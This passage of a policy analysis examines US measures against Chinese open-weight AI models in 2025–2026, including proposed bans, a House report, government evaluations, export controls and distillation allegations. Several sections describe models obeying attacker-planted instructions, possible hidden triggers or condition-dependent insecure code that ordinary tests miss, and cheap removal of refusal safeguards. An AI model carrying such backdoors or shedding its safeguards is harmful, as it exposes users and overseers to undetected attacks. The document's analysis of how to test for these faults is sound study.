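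On 20 July 2026, just after Moonshot released Kimi K3, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* described the administration's plans to restrict Chinese models. The Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese AI developers to the Entity List. In the summer of 2025, it also circulated draft rules that would have used its supply-chain powers against Chinese open-weight models. The NSA and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director considered a security advisory on Chinese developers. The White House considered an executive order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for a breach.

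Axios based its account on two unnamed people, and neither the White House nor the Commerce Department responded to it. One of the unnamed people, the source for three of the four measures, also complained that leading AI companies or their allies brought the administration a new idea for banning open-source models every three to five months, so this person probably sympathised with the side that won.

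Axios' source said that adding a developer to the Entity List would "effectively cut off" American access to it, but Z.ai has been on the list since January 2025 and Americans still download its models. A listing would matter more to companies that need a commercial agreement with the developer, or whose lawyers would rather avoid a blacklisted firm.

The hosting order could have been much stricter. A version that literally required hosts to guarantee that a model had no hidden flaws would have amounted to a ban, because nobody can guarantee that. If the order had only made hosts liable for breaches, they could have bought insurance and raised their prices.

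Axios reports that officials who feared regulation would stifle innovation stopped all four. It names Sriram Krishnan, a former White House adviser, as one of the influential figures who had since left. Reuters attributed the delay in listing DeepSeek to the administration's wish to avoid friction with Beijing. The interagency committee had approved the listing in 2025, according to Global Times' *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026), which relays the Reuters story. Both reasons may have played a part, and neither concerns how a model performed in a test.

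| Considered in 2025 | Nearest measure adopted by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Entity List additions for Chinese AI developers | Seven companies in Southeast Asia, over chip diversion |
| Security advisory on Chinese developers | The September 2026 advisory on distillation |
| Executive order on hosting | None made public |
| Supply-chain rules on open-weight models | None made public; the DHS order covers only federal agencies and contractors |

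Bot Mutiny reports that the Entity List additions were the Megaspeed group, whose export applications the government will now presume to deny. The group does not develop models. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announces the Commerce Department's other new rule that month, which also concerns chips, specifically those that customers reach remotely through data centres in third countries. An American company could therefore use a Chinese model in December 2026 about as freely as two years earlier.

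It may have felt less free to do so. One of Axios' sources said the real process was "slower and more durable" than a ban and pointed to procurement rules, threats of listing and public pressure on companies that use Chinese models.

### The House investigation

Much of that public pressure came from Congress. On 29 April 2026 the chairmen of two House committees, Andrew Garbarino of Homeland Security and John Moolenaar of the Select Committee on China, opened a joint investigation with letters to Airbnb and Anysphere. The House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026) names DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and MiniMax as developers of concern. The committees had already concluded that the two American companies' decisions to build on Chinese models "threaten critical infrastructure Americans use every day",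 according to a statement that ANI (2026) quoted two days later. They added DoorDash to the investigation in July.

IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. One version handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Anysphere had built Composer 2, the main model in its Cursor coding tool, on one of Moonshot's models. This became public only after an independent developer worked it out.

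The committees published their report, *Beijing's AI Playbook*, on 20 November. The table lists its five findings with the main evidence for each, drawn from the foreword and Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026).

| Finding | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| American businesses already use Chinese open-weight models widely, and much of the use is hard to track | Chinese models made up 41% of a year's downloads on the leading model-sharing site, and users need no contract with the developer |
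| Cost, customisation and near-frontier performance drive adoption, and the US has no competitive open-weight alternative | The best American open-weight model came tenth in an independent ranking, behind six Chinese ones |
| Much of China's apparent progress comes from American models, and American firms help supply the training data | The distillation advisory, and a Forbes report of $500 million a year in data sales |
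| Beijing uses open weights deliberately to make other countries dependent, and has begun to charge for it | State Council instructions, state investment, subsidised computing and stricter licences |
| The risks grow as the models improve, and ordinary evaluations may miss differences in behaviour | Less secure code on sensitive topics, GLM-5.3's cyber skills and the low cost of removing safeguards |

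The evidence that American companies depend on Chinese models is mixed. In its press release, the House Select Committee on China accused China of trying to get American companies "addicted". DoorDash told investigators that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months, but that it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately. Airbnb and DoorDash had paid Chinese developers nothing. A developer can put stricter terms on its next model, but it can't raise the price of a model that customers have already downloaded. The comparison with Huawei, whose equipment carriers had to remove from their towers, therefore looks strained for most of these uses.

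The committees also conceded that running a model in the United States substantially reduces the risk of sending user data to China, which was the three companies' main defence. But Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, told The Record that companies would "as always, ignore security and safety issues" to save money (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). Airbnb's choice of American servers is some evidence against his claim.

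Other evidence came from Chinese military purchasing records. A July tender for an army cyber training facility required DeepSeek, and another project called for models from four Chinese developers on a network cut off from the internet. The committees noted that large American companies use some of the same model families. But anyone can download these models, so the army's use is weak evidence of the developers' intentions. If anything, it makes a deliberately planted flaw somewhat less likely, since the army would have to be sure its own copies were clean.

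The recommendations that Bot Mutiny and The Record describe, out of 12 in the report, don't include a general ban on private use. The committees want to keep Chinese models out of federal systems and contract work, with a narrow waiver process, and out of high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. For everyone else, they propose a standard for tracing a model's origin and an "AI bill of materials" listing the models in a product for buyers. Anysphere could keep selling Composer 2, but its customers might know the model's origin. The committees also call for an American open-weight programme and systematic evaluation of Chinese models.

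### What the House report takes from CAISI

In the foreword published by the House Homeland Security Committee, the chairmen credit NIST, CAISI's parent agency, with identifying Zhipu's latest model as the most cyber-capable open-weight model to date, which is CAISI's September finding on GLM-5.3. They also cite a stronger claim from an American developer, that the model can build complete exploits on its own at a level comparable to Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Bot Mutiny's summary merges the two claims into a "NIST and frontier-developer assessment", which makes a company's comparison with its competitor appear to have government backing.

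The chairmen conclude from this evidence that the assumption that Chinese models "remain safely six months behind" no longer holds in critical areas, particularly cybersecurity. CAISI's ranking alone can't support that conclusion, because a model can be the best open-weight model and still be a year behind the closed ones.

The Mythos comparison is some evidence of how far Chinese models lag, since Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 only a little over four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. But in October Epoch AI estimated GLM-5.3's cyber lag at six to seven months, almost exactly the figure the chairmen reject, so the lag had not clearly collapsed. The chairmen have a better case against the word "safely", because a six-month lag is little reassurance if the model released after it can break into a bank's systems.

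In late September and early October 2026, an attacker breached several South Korean banks and other financial institutions, reportedly with a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. The attack is a good reason to worry about capable open-weight models and to strengthen banks' defences, but it is a poor reason to stop Airbnb from summarising support calls with Qwen, because the attacker would still have had the tool.

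### When ordinary tests may miss the problem

The fifth finding, that models' behaviour "can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect", makes it harder to rely on tests when deciding which models to allow.

A clean test result is weaker evidence against a planted flaw if the test is likely to miss one. Suppose officials think there is a 1% chance that a model contains such a flaw. If the test would catch it 90% of the time, a clean result lowers that chance to about 0.1%. If the test would catch it only 1% of the time, the chance after a clean result is still 0.99%. The officials have then learned almost nothing about the model, and their decision depends on what they already thought of its developer.

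CAISI found that DeepSeek's 2025 models often obeyed instructions planted by an attacker. That finding stands even if the tests missed other behaviour, because undiscovered behaviour wouldn't make the models safer. But a test can justify a ban only for the fault it found. A case for banning a model over faults that tests can't detect has to rest on the company, its government and the law it operates under, and CAISI's scores don't strengthen that case. There is also no clear point at which to lift such a ban, because the developer can't fix a fault that nobody has found.

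The committees' evidence suggests that the problem is narrower than this. They cite independent researchers whose tests found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned a politically sensitive subject. A standard coding benchmark could easily miss this. If a model writes insecure code for 20% of ordinary requests and 30% of those that mention Tibet, and one request in 1,000 mentions Tibet, the overall rate rises by a hundredth of a percentage point. But a tester who gives the model the same 500 tasks with and without the mention would expect about 150 failures with it and 100 without, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance.

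Paired tests like this work when the tester can guess the trigger, but they are of little use against a secret phrase. The sensible response to the finding is therefore to run many more targeted tests, and to judge a model by its developer's origin only for work where even a small remaining risk is unacceptable. The committees' own call for systematic evaluation supports this view, since it would be pointless if evaluation could never find anything.

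The proposed waiver is harder to reconcile with the finding, because if no test can count in a model's favour, an agency could get a waiver only by showing that it badly needs the model.

### Restrict, test or compete

Pressure for a broader restriction grew after Kimi K3. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Trump under Pressure from All Sides over Chinese AI Surge* (2026) reports that White House officials said Moonshot had built the model by distilling Anthropic's most powerful model. Bloomberg's *US House to Weigh Penalties on AI Model Copying by Chinese Firms* (2026) describes a bill from Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, that would have the government identify Chinese and Russian entities that copy American models in this way and consider blacklisting or sanctioning them. Because the penalties would depend on how a company built its model, they could apply even if the model passed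 every safety test.

*Test, Standardize, Restrict* (Remler, 2026), published in August in the law and policy journal Just Security, rejected both a ban and inaction. The order of the steps in the title matters because the 2025 measures would have started with restriction. A policy that begins with testing can treat Kimi differently from GLM, and an app differently from an offline copy.

The CNAS report *Red Lines* has the most detailed plan for the testing. It proposes a published risk assessment within 72 hours of each release, a classified Department of Energy programme that would attack the models to find their weaknesses, security testing practices for cloud companies that host models from untrusted developers, and twice-yearly reports on China's AI industry. The cloud proposal would give companies a way to check a model without requiring them to sign a guarantee they couldn't honestly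 give, as the abandoned hosting order would have done.

Seventy-two hours is very little time for an evaluation. CAISI took 36 days to publish on Kimi K2 Thinking, 31 on GLM-5.2 and 34 on GLM-5.3. The joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3 took about a week, and the two institutes completed only some of their tests. It appeared before Moonshot published the weights on 27 July (Feng, 2026, *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans*). When a developer announces a model before releasing the weights, the government has time for a useful first look. Three days is probably enough to rerun a fixed set of hijacking and cyber tests, but it isn't enough to search for hidden behaviour, and a clean result from a rushed evaluation could reassure buyers more than it should.

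David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House on AI, attributed the talk of bans to commercial motives, writing on X in July that the leading closed developers "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition". OpenAI and Anthropic would indeed gain customers from a ban, and the most alarming claim in the House foreword, about GLM-5.3's exploits, comes from Anthropic researchers. Anthropic's commercial interest doesn't make the claim false, though. UK AISI, which sells no models, found in December that Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5 on three simulated networks.

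Other proposals would promote American open-weight models as competitors to Chinese ones instead of banning the Chinese models. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, calls for making safer American open-weight models a national priority and warns that the US would otherwise cede the field to China. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes a legal safe harbour for American open weights. In September a bill to promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones advanced in Congress, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). A good American model would draw away customers like DoorDash, which chose on price and performance, without any enforcement. It would do much less to prevent misuse, because attackers can strip the safeguards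 from American weights too. The House report gives $4,400 as the cost of cutting the refusal rate of Zhipu's model from about 95% to between 3% and 6%.

Chinese commentators expect restrictions to fail. *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes the technology analyst Ma Jihua, who calls American adoption a natural market choice and doubts that Washington could enforce a ban. Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese trade academy, argues that restrictions would distort the American market and hold back its technology. Both men are clearly partial, but evidence from Airbnb and DoorDash supports their account of why companies choose these models. The foreign ministry's description of AI as an "international public good" is harder to accept because, according to the House chairmen, Beijing has reportedly considered restricting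 foreign access to its most advanced models.

### Legal obstacles to a general ban

The government can refuse to buy almost anything, but it is much harder to forbid private citizens to download something a foreign company has published.

One obstacle is the law that the Commerce Department's supply-chain rules rest on, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. Congress has amended it to stop presidents from using it to regulate the import of "information or informational materials". In 2020 federal judges relied partly on this exception when they blocked the first Trump administration's orders against TikTok. A developer or user could argue that a file of published weights is also informational material. Congress could avoid the problem by passing a new law, as it did for TikTok in 2024.

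A new law would still have to satisfy the First Amendment. In the 1990s the government required a licence to publish encryption software online. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a challenge to that rule, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The Supreme Court had ruled in *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965) that the government could not require Americans to request delivery of communist propaganda sent from abroad. Together these cases suggest that Americans may have a right to receive code from China.

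Weights are less certain to count as speech than source code, because programmers read each other's code but nobody reads billions of parameters to learn what the developer thinks. Even for code, protection is limited. Another appeals court, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), accepted that code is speech but still upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did. A court could uphold restrictions on a model that builds cyberattacks for the same reason.

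The Supreme Court's TikTok decision of 17 January 2025 would probably support a ban on DeepSeek's app, but its reasoning doesn't extend to a copy of Qwen on an American server. The justices upheld a law that forced TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned, and they relied on the danger that China would collect data from 170 million American users. The House committees accept that the data risk is much smaller when a model runs on an American server. The government would need another justification for a ban there, and cyber danger is a weak one because foreign criminals could still download the same file.

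Narrower rules would be easier to defend. A rule against running a Chinese model in a power station's control room would regulate how a utility operates and leave everyone free to publish, download and study the weights. Disclosure rules, such as the proposed bill of materials, would also leave the weights available.

An outright ban could also be nearly impossible to enforce because the weights can be downloaded, as Uko (2026) notes in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*. Large companies would mostly comply because they worry about auditors and government lawyers. A small company could rename a model it had already downloaded, and an inspector would have to identify it from its behaviour or its files, as the independent developer did with Composer 2.

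## How the findings were used in the debate over chip export controls

The US government can't recall a Chinese model that Americans have already downloaded, but it can try to limit the chips Chinese companies use to train the next one. The House Select Committee on China linked Americans' use of Chinese models to Chinese companies' access to chips in *DeepSeek Unmasked*, a report published on 16 April 2025, more than five months before CAISI's first evaluation.

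### *DeepSeek Unmasked*

The committee based its four findings on other people's research, company statements and documents, and did not test a model itself. It opened by citing an unnamed American AI executive, who said the US lead was "closer to three months" than to the 18 months some in the industry claimed. It gave no measurement for either number.

| Finding | Main evidence | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
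| DeepSeek sends Americans' data to China | Its privacy policy, and a security firm's discovery of links to China Mobile in the web login page | The committee conceded that the extent of data transmission was "unconfirmed" |
| DeepSeek manipulates answers as Chinese law requires | A test in which it altered or suppressed 85% of its answers | The questions were all on politically sensitive topics |
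| DeepSeek "highly likely" used unlawful distillation | A letter from OpenAI and meetings with industry leaders | OpenAI competes with DeepSeek |
| DeepSeek uses tens of thousands of restricted Nvidia chips | An estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis | Most of the chips may have been legal when Nvidia sold them |

The finding about chips mattered most for export policy. SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had access to 10,000 A100s, 10,000 H100s, 10,000 H800s and 30,000 H20s. Chinese companies could buy A100s legally until October 2022, H800s until October 2023 and H20s until the month of the committee's report. Up to 50,000 of the 60,000 chips may therefore have been bought legally, and only the H100s suggest that someone evaded the controls.

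The committee concluded that the rules were too loose. It wanted the government to restrict the H20, control remote access to American chips, make chipmakers track their customers and require technology that reports a chip's location. It also called for a federal procurement ban on Chinese models. The government blocked the H20 the same month and restricted remote access 19 months later.

The committee also called DeepSeek a warning that China could innovate rapidly "despite U.S. efforts to stop them". Opponents of export controls could use the same point to argue that the controls don't work.

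### US chip policy up to December 2026

The Commerce Department's first controls, in October 2022, covered Nvidia's A100 and H100 but not the H800, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips. Officials knew by that December that the H800 would defeat the purpose of the controls, according to *DeepSeek*, an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The department did not ban the H800 until October 2023.

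Nvidia then sold China the H20. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) puts the H100's computing performance at 6.7 times the H20's. But Feith (2026), a former National Security Council official, told the Senate Banking Committee that the H20's fast memory made it useful for running AI on a large scale.

The Trump administration blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025. Nvidia said officials had cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Three months later, the administration let sales resume (Becher, 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told CNBC that the H20 was not even Nvidia's third-best chip, and that he wanted Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology.

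On 8 December 2025 President Trump went further, announcing that Nvidia could sell China the much stronger H200, and its competitor AMD the comparable MI325X, in return for a 25% fee to the US government. *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* (JD Supra, 2026) reports these terms and quotes him saying that the policy would support American jobs and manufacturing and benefit taxpayers. Four days later, CAISI published its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking.

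The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) carried out the policy. It replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review of licence applications for chips below set limits on computing performance and memory speed. An exporter must certify that sales to China won't delay American orders and won't exceed half the number of the same chip shipped to American customers. An independent American laboratory must test the chips to confirm their specifications. The rule's preamble cites no test of an AI model.

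Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, said in a bureau release (2026) that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

Few chips were exported at first. ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026) reports that by 11 May 2026 the bureau had approved sales of 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips, out of more than 3.4 million that Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Kessler pressed his staff to speed up approvals. But in July he told Congress that there had been only "minimal exports", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

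Beijing may have been the main obstacle to H200 sales in China. David Sacks said China was "rejecting" the chip (Roy, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*, 2026). Feith suggested that some Chinese officials wanted to force the country's AI companies to rely on Huawei's chips. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips in its third quarter but had stopped shipping them by 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

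On 31 May 2026 the Commerce Department stated that Chinese-owned companies outside China also need a licence for advanced chips. The department told Quartz (2026) that this requirement dated from 2023. Tom's Hardware (2026) reported a claim that Chinese subsidiaries had already bought hundreds of thousands of chips because the department had not been enforcing the requirement.

The remote-access rule followed on 16 November. It requires foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies to identify their end users, and it adds licensing requirements for chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security said the rule was meant to stop companies from evading existing limits through third countries. It added, unusually, that the Treasury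 and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule.

Four days later Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "The proper chip restrictions are in place." At the start of December 2026, Nvidia still could not sell its newer Blackwell chips to China. It could legally sell the H200 there with a licence but wasn't shipping it.

### Who used which number

Witnesses and analysts who gave a figure for the capability gap in the spring of 2026 usually put it at seven months, which was Epoch AI's average. CAISI did not publish its eight-month estimate until May.

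At a Select Committee hearing on 16 April, Mahmood (2026), in *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, cited the seven-month lag and attributed much of China's progress to distillation. Mahmood works at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration. Chan, a scholar at the Brookings Institution, told the same hearing that China lagged by "several months or more". He attributed Chinese developers' shortage of computing power to export controls and a lack of capital. The Coalition for a Prosperous America quotes him as saying that the controls were "not a panacea, but they have bought us some time".

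Others relied on statements by Chinese executives instead of a gap between American and Chinese models. The South China Morning Post reported that Representative John Moolenaar quoted DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng as saying that the company's problem was the chip embargo, not funding. Alperovitch, another witness, used the same quotation. The remark appears to date from July 2024, the date that CSIS's *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* gives for a near-identical one. It is good evidence that DeepSeek was short of chips before it built R1, but much weaker evidence about its situation in 2026.

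In 2025, people had already drawn opposite conclusions about export controls from DeepSeek's success. Some lawmakers worried that R1 showed the controls had failed. Helen Toner of Georgetown University discussed DeepSeek at a House hearing that May and still called the controls "a huge success", or at least said they showed signs of being one, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Lawmakers Hear Mixed Feedback on How Best to Protect AI Tech Lead* (2025).

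After DeepSeek released V4, two fellows at the Council on Foreign Relations used the same seven-month American lead to argue for different policies. Chris McGuire wrote that limits on computing power had helped produce the lead, and that closing the loopholes in them would extend it to "years, not months". Jessica Brandt wanted to protect the lead by punishing companies that distil American models. A third fellow, Michael Horowitz, thought the lead was the wrong thing to focus on, because cheap second-best models could still win more users worldwide.

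The main official statements on chips that November do not include the eight-month figure. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), Moolenaar said the remote-access rule would protect "America's lead in the AI race" but did not say how large the lead was. Senator Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, wrote to Lutnick that America could not keep its leadership in AI unless his department enforced its own controls (Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Tells Lutnick* (2026)).

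Feith, who testified six weeks after CAISI published its estimate, relied on chip comparisons. He told senators that Nvidia's best chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's, and that Huawei would make only 1% to 2% as much AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026. These figures are more relevant to chip policy than a benchmark score because they describe what the controls directly limit.

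### Four arguments from one gap

CAISI's eight months can support any of four conclusions, depending on what else the speaker assumes.

| Conclusion | What the speaker points to | Missing premise |
|---|---|---|
| The controls work | The US leads by eight months | The lead would be shorter without them |
| The controls have failed | China is only eight months behind | The lead would be just as long without them |
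| Chip sales are safe | The US leads by eight months | The chips would not shorten the lead by much |
| Chip sales are dangerous | China is only eight months behind | The chips would shorten the lead, and a shorter lead would do serious harm |

The disagreement over whether the export controls work is about how far Chinese models would trail American ones without them, which nobody has observed. The controls account for six months of the current eight-month gap if it would otherwise have been two months, and for none of it if it would have been eight months anyway.

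Some critics believe the controls helped China, and that without them it could have been more than eight months behind, because scarcity forced Chinese engineers to find methods that needed less computing. V4 gives this idea some support, since it can take in a million tokens at once with a fraction of the computing its predecessor would have needed. But McGuire observes that American companies have been making similar gains in efficiency, and they have far more chips. Critics would also have to show that Chinese engineers would have achieved less with better hardware, which seems unlikely because their companies complain so much about lacking it.

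CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* makes the more modest claim that controls can "at best slow and disrupt" Chinese efforts. A gap of either two or eight months is compatible with that claim.

The argument over sales depends on how many months a shipment of chips would gain China, which is unknown. Feith cites an estimate that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought in computing power equal to about 660,000 H100s, or about a third of China's total, which implies a total of around two million. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so the 879,868 H200s that the bureau approved would have raised that total by about 44%.

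Suppose a developer's progress depends only on its effective computing power, which is its chips' power adjusted for improvements in method. If the frontier's effective computing power grows tenfold a year, chips that give a developer a 44% increase advance it by 12 × log(1.44) ÷ log(10), or about two months. If the frontier's grows threefold a year, the same chips advance the developer by about four months.

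Nvidia delivered far fewer chips than the bureau approved. At an assumed $25,000 each, $2.4 billion buys 96,000 chips, which is about 5% of China's total and equivalent to only one or two weeks of progress. The true effect of either shipment would probably be smaller, because companies use many of their chips to serve customers and several competing developers would have shared the shipment.

Supporters and opponents of chip sales could both accept the eight-month figure. Supporters could call the third-quarter deliveries trivial, while opponents could say that the full set of approvals put up to half the lead at risk. Both arguments would take only the eight-month figure from the benchmark results, and would otherwise depend on the number of chips and an assumed growth rate.

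An opponent also has to explain why losing two months would be harmful. One reason is UK AISI's view that the gap gives defenders time to fix flaws before attackers get the same tools. Nobody in the chip debate appears to have made a comparable case for mathematics, where V4 was almost level with GPT-5.5.

### Why a benchmark gap can't isolate the effect of the controls

Chinese developers still had access to American chips under the controls. In the year the A800 and H800 were legal, Nvidia's sales to China exceeded $9 billion, according to CSIS. Developers can train models on chips from that period for years, so the October 2023 ban would have affected them gradually.

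Smuggling also makes the effect of the controls harder to judge, and estimates of its scale are very uncertain. The 660,000 that Feith cites is the middle of a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. In March 2026 federal prosecutors accused a co-founder of Super Micro, an American server maker, of taking part in a $2.5 billion scheme to send restricted Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia. Feith argues that companies would not go to such lengths if the controls weren't hurting them, and he is right that people don't smuggle what they can easily get. But if smuggling really supplied a third of China's computing power, the measured gap is the result of badly leaking controls and can't be used to predict the effect of tight ones.

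Chinese companies can also use American chips without importing them. Until November 2026, they could rent them from a data centre in Malaysia, and they can buy them through a foreign subsidiary. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that White House science adviser Michael Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had access to Nvidia's GB300s, which are export-controlled Blackwell systems.

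Chinese chips also rely partly on foreign manufacturing. RAND notes that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made at least hundreds of thousands of export-controlled AI chip dies (the pieces of silicon that hold a chip's circuits) for Huawei before the first reports of it in October 2024.

Accounts differ on which chips DeepSeek used to train V4. McGuire reports that American officials say it used smuggled Blackwells. *Where Are They Now*, by the newsletter writer eyeonchina, cites other sources who suggest a mix of Nvidia H800s and Huawei Ascend chips. DeepSeek's technical report doesn't name the training chips. The eight-month lag is much closer to a test of the export controls if the other sources are right, because DeepSeek would then have trained V4 on a legal stockpile and domestic hardware rather than on chips the controls were supposed to deny it.

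Some of the gap has nothing to do with chips. Chan's point about capital is important because a company that can't afford more H200s will lag with or without a ban. The gap could also change if researchers chose to work elsewhere, even if access to chips stayed the same. Mahmood cites a figure that about 38% of the top AI researchers at American institutions took their first degrees in China. The gap also grows when American companies make faster progress, even if nothing changes in China.

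Benchmarks can also fail to measure a real effect of the controls. McGuire writes that DeepSeek could not offer V4 Pro to most customers at launch because it lacked the chips. CAISI ran the model on rented cloud hardware, so this shortage did not affect its score. Chip controls might limit how many people a Chinese company can serve more than they limit how capable its best model is, and the eight-month figure would not reflect that effect.

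### The distillation advisory

Distillation is the hardest of these other causes to separate from the effect of chips, because it can replace some of the computing a developer would otherwise have to do. In their September 2026 advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI called it the core of the Chinese companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement". They said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024.

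According to the agencies, the companies reached those models through ordinary APIs, cloud providers and a grey market of resellers known as "transfer stations", which hide where a request comes from. The companies shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers and switched automatically to another route when one was blocked. They collected the models' written reasoning as well as their answers. The agencies also called DeepSeek's stated training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of this data.

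The advisory lists the models that each company copied and the skills it wanted to reproduce, which is more specific than most public accusations. But some of the dates for DeepSeek conflict with the models' release dates. The agencies say that DeepSeek copied 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 the next month, before any of the four Claude models on the list had come out. GPT-5 and two of those Claude models came out only in August and September 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions, such as V3.1, but their account can't be correct as written for the original R1, which alarmed Washington in January 2025.

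Somewhat oddly, the entry for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI lets anyone download and adapt. The entry's most serious allegation is that Moonshot used a "significant" amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Moonshot announced K3 only about five weeks after Fable 5 came out, which is enough time to refine an existing model but hardly enough to build one.

DeepSeek had denied part of the charge a year earlier. In 2025, its researchers told referees for the journal *Nature* that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that the web pages in its training data included text written by other companies' AI. This reply doesn't cover DeepSeek's later models or the other five companies.

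American developers have given more detail. Mahmood cites Anthropic's count of more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, with MiniMax responsible for over 13 million of the exchanges. Horowitz attributed all 16 million to DeepSeek, but by Anthropic's count DeepSeek was responsible for at most about three million. Anthropic competes with all these companies, but it is the only party with the account records.

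The volume alone doesn't show whether distillation is the core of Chinese AI. If each exchange contained 2,000 tokens, 16 million exchanges would total 32 billion tokens, or about 0.2% of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek trained V3. But a small amount of well-chosen text can make a large difference late in training, when a developer is teaching a model to reason or use tools.

Mahmood thinks that distillation may explain why Chinese models stay a few months behind. He argues that a developer copying the leader would follow at a steady lag, while independent research would be "highly unlikely" to do so. But the lag hasn't been very steady, with Epoch AI's estimates ranging from four months to 14. Published research and staff who change jobs would also help a follower keep pace. Mahmood concedes that it is "hard to estimate" how much distillation speeds up Chinese AI.

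The Decoder offers a more testable version of this argument. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a company that copied Claude's answers would collect few examples of advanced hacking. This could explain why Kimi K3 did well on general benchmarks but badly on ExploitBench. But within a month, GLM-5.3 did much better on ExploitBench after training on cyber tasks, according to Z.ai's own test. Kimi K3's low score may therefore mean only that Moonshot hadn't yet trained it for hacking.

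If distillation accounts for much of China's progress, chip controls are at best a partial remedy. The advisory's three immediate recommendations, none of which concerns chips, are for American AI companies to detect suspicious accounts, subtly alter the answers they give to suspected copiers, and share intelligence. But training on copied answers still takes computing power, so chip controls and measures against distillation could reinforce each other.

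### Data that could identify the effect

To measure the effect of the controls, a researcher would need to know how much computing power went into each major Chinese model, which chips provided it, and how the developer got those chips. The researcher could then check whether companies that lost access to chips fell further behind than similar companies that didn't.

The H200 licences nearly provide such a comparison. By May 2026 the bureau had approved 150,000 chips for Tencent and its subsidiaries, 75,000 for Alibaba and 43,000 for Baidu. If those chips had arrived, a researcher could have compared each company's progress before and after delivery with the progress of companies that got none. But there are only a few companies, the bureau did not choose them at random, and Nvidia stopped shipping within months.

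The H20 ban of 2025 is even less useful as an experiment, because it lasted three months and companies could keep using the chips they already had.

Existing studies mostly estimate factors that determine how long the controls delayed China, rather than the delay itself. The figures for smuggling narrow down how many chips China has, and RAND's comparison of the H20 with the H100 indicates how much harder DeepSeek's work would have been if Washington had banned the H800 sooner. Allen (2025), an analyst at CSIS, described to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee what China might have built if the Biden administration had not blocked advanced chips, and called that outcome "possible, perhaps even likely". This is an informed judgement about the right counterfactual, but it isn't an estimate of the delay in months.

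The November 2026 rule may eventually help by requiring foreign data centres to identify the Chinese companies that rent their chips. The Commerce Department will then have records of this supply, which outsiders have so far had to guess at. CAISI, which is part of the department, could compare those records with its own evaluation scores.

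## Whether the evaluations were designed to inform decisions or to justify them

Politicians often quoted CAISI's scores when they defended bans or chip controls, but the decisions rarely depended on them. Hartford concluded that CAISI's first evaluation was a political document. CAISI's defenders can reply that a measurement can be sound even if politicians quote it badly.

Outsiders can't see what CAISI's staff or their superiors intended, but they can put four questions to the public record:

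1. Did the evaluation come before the decision?
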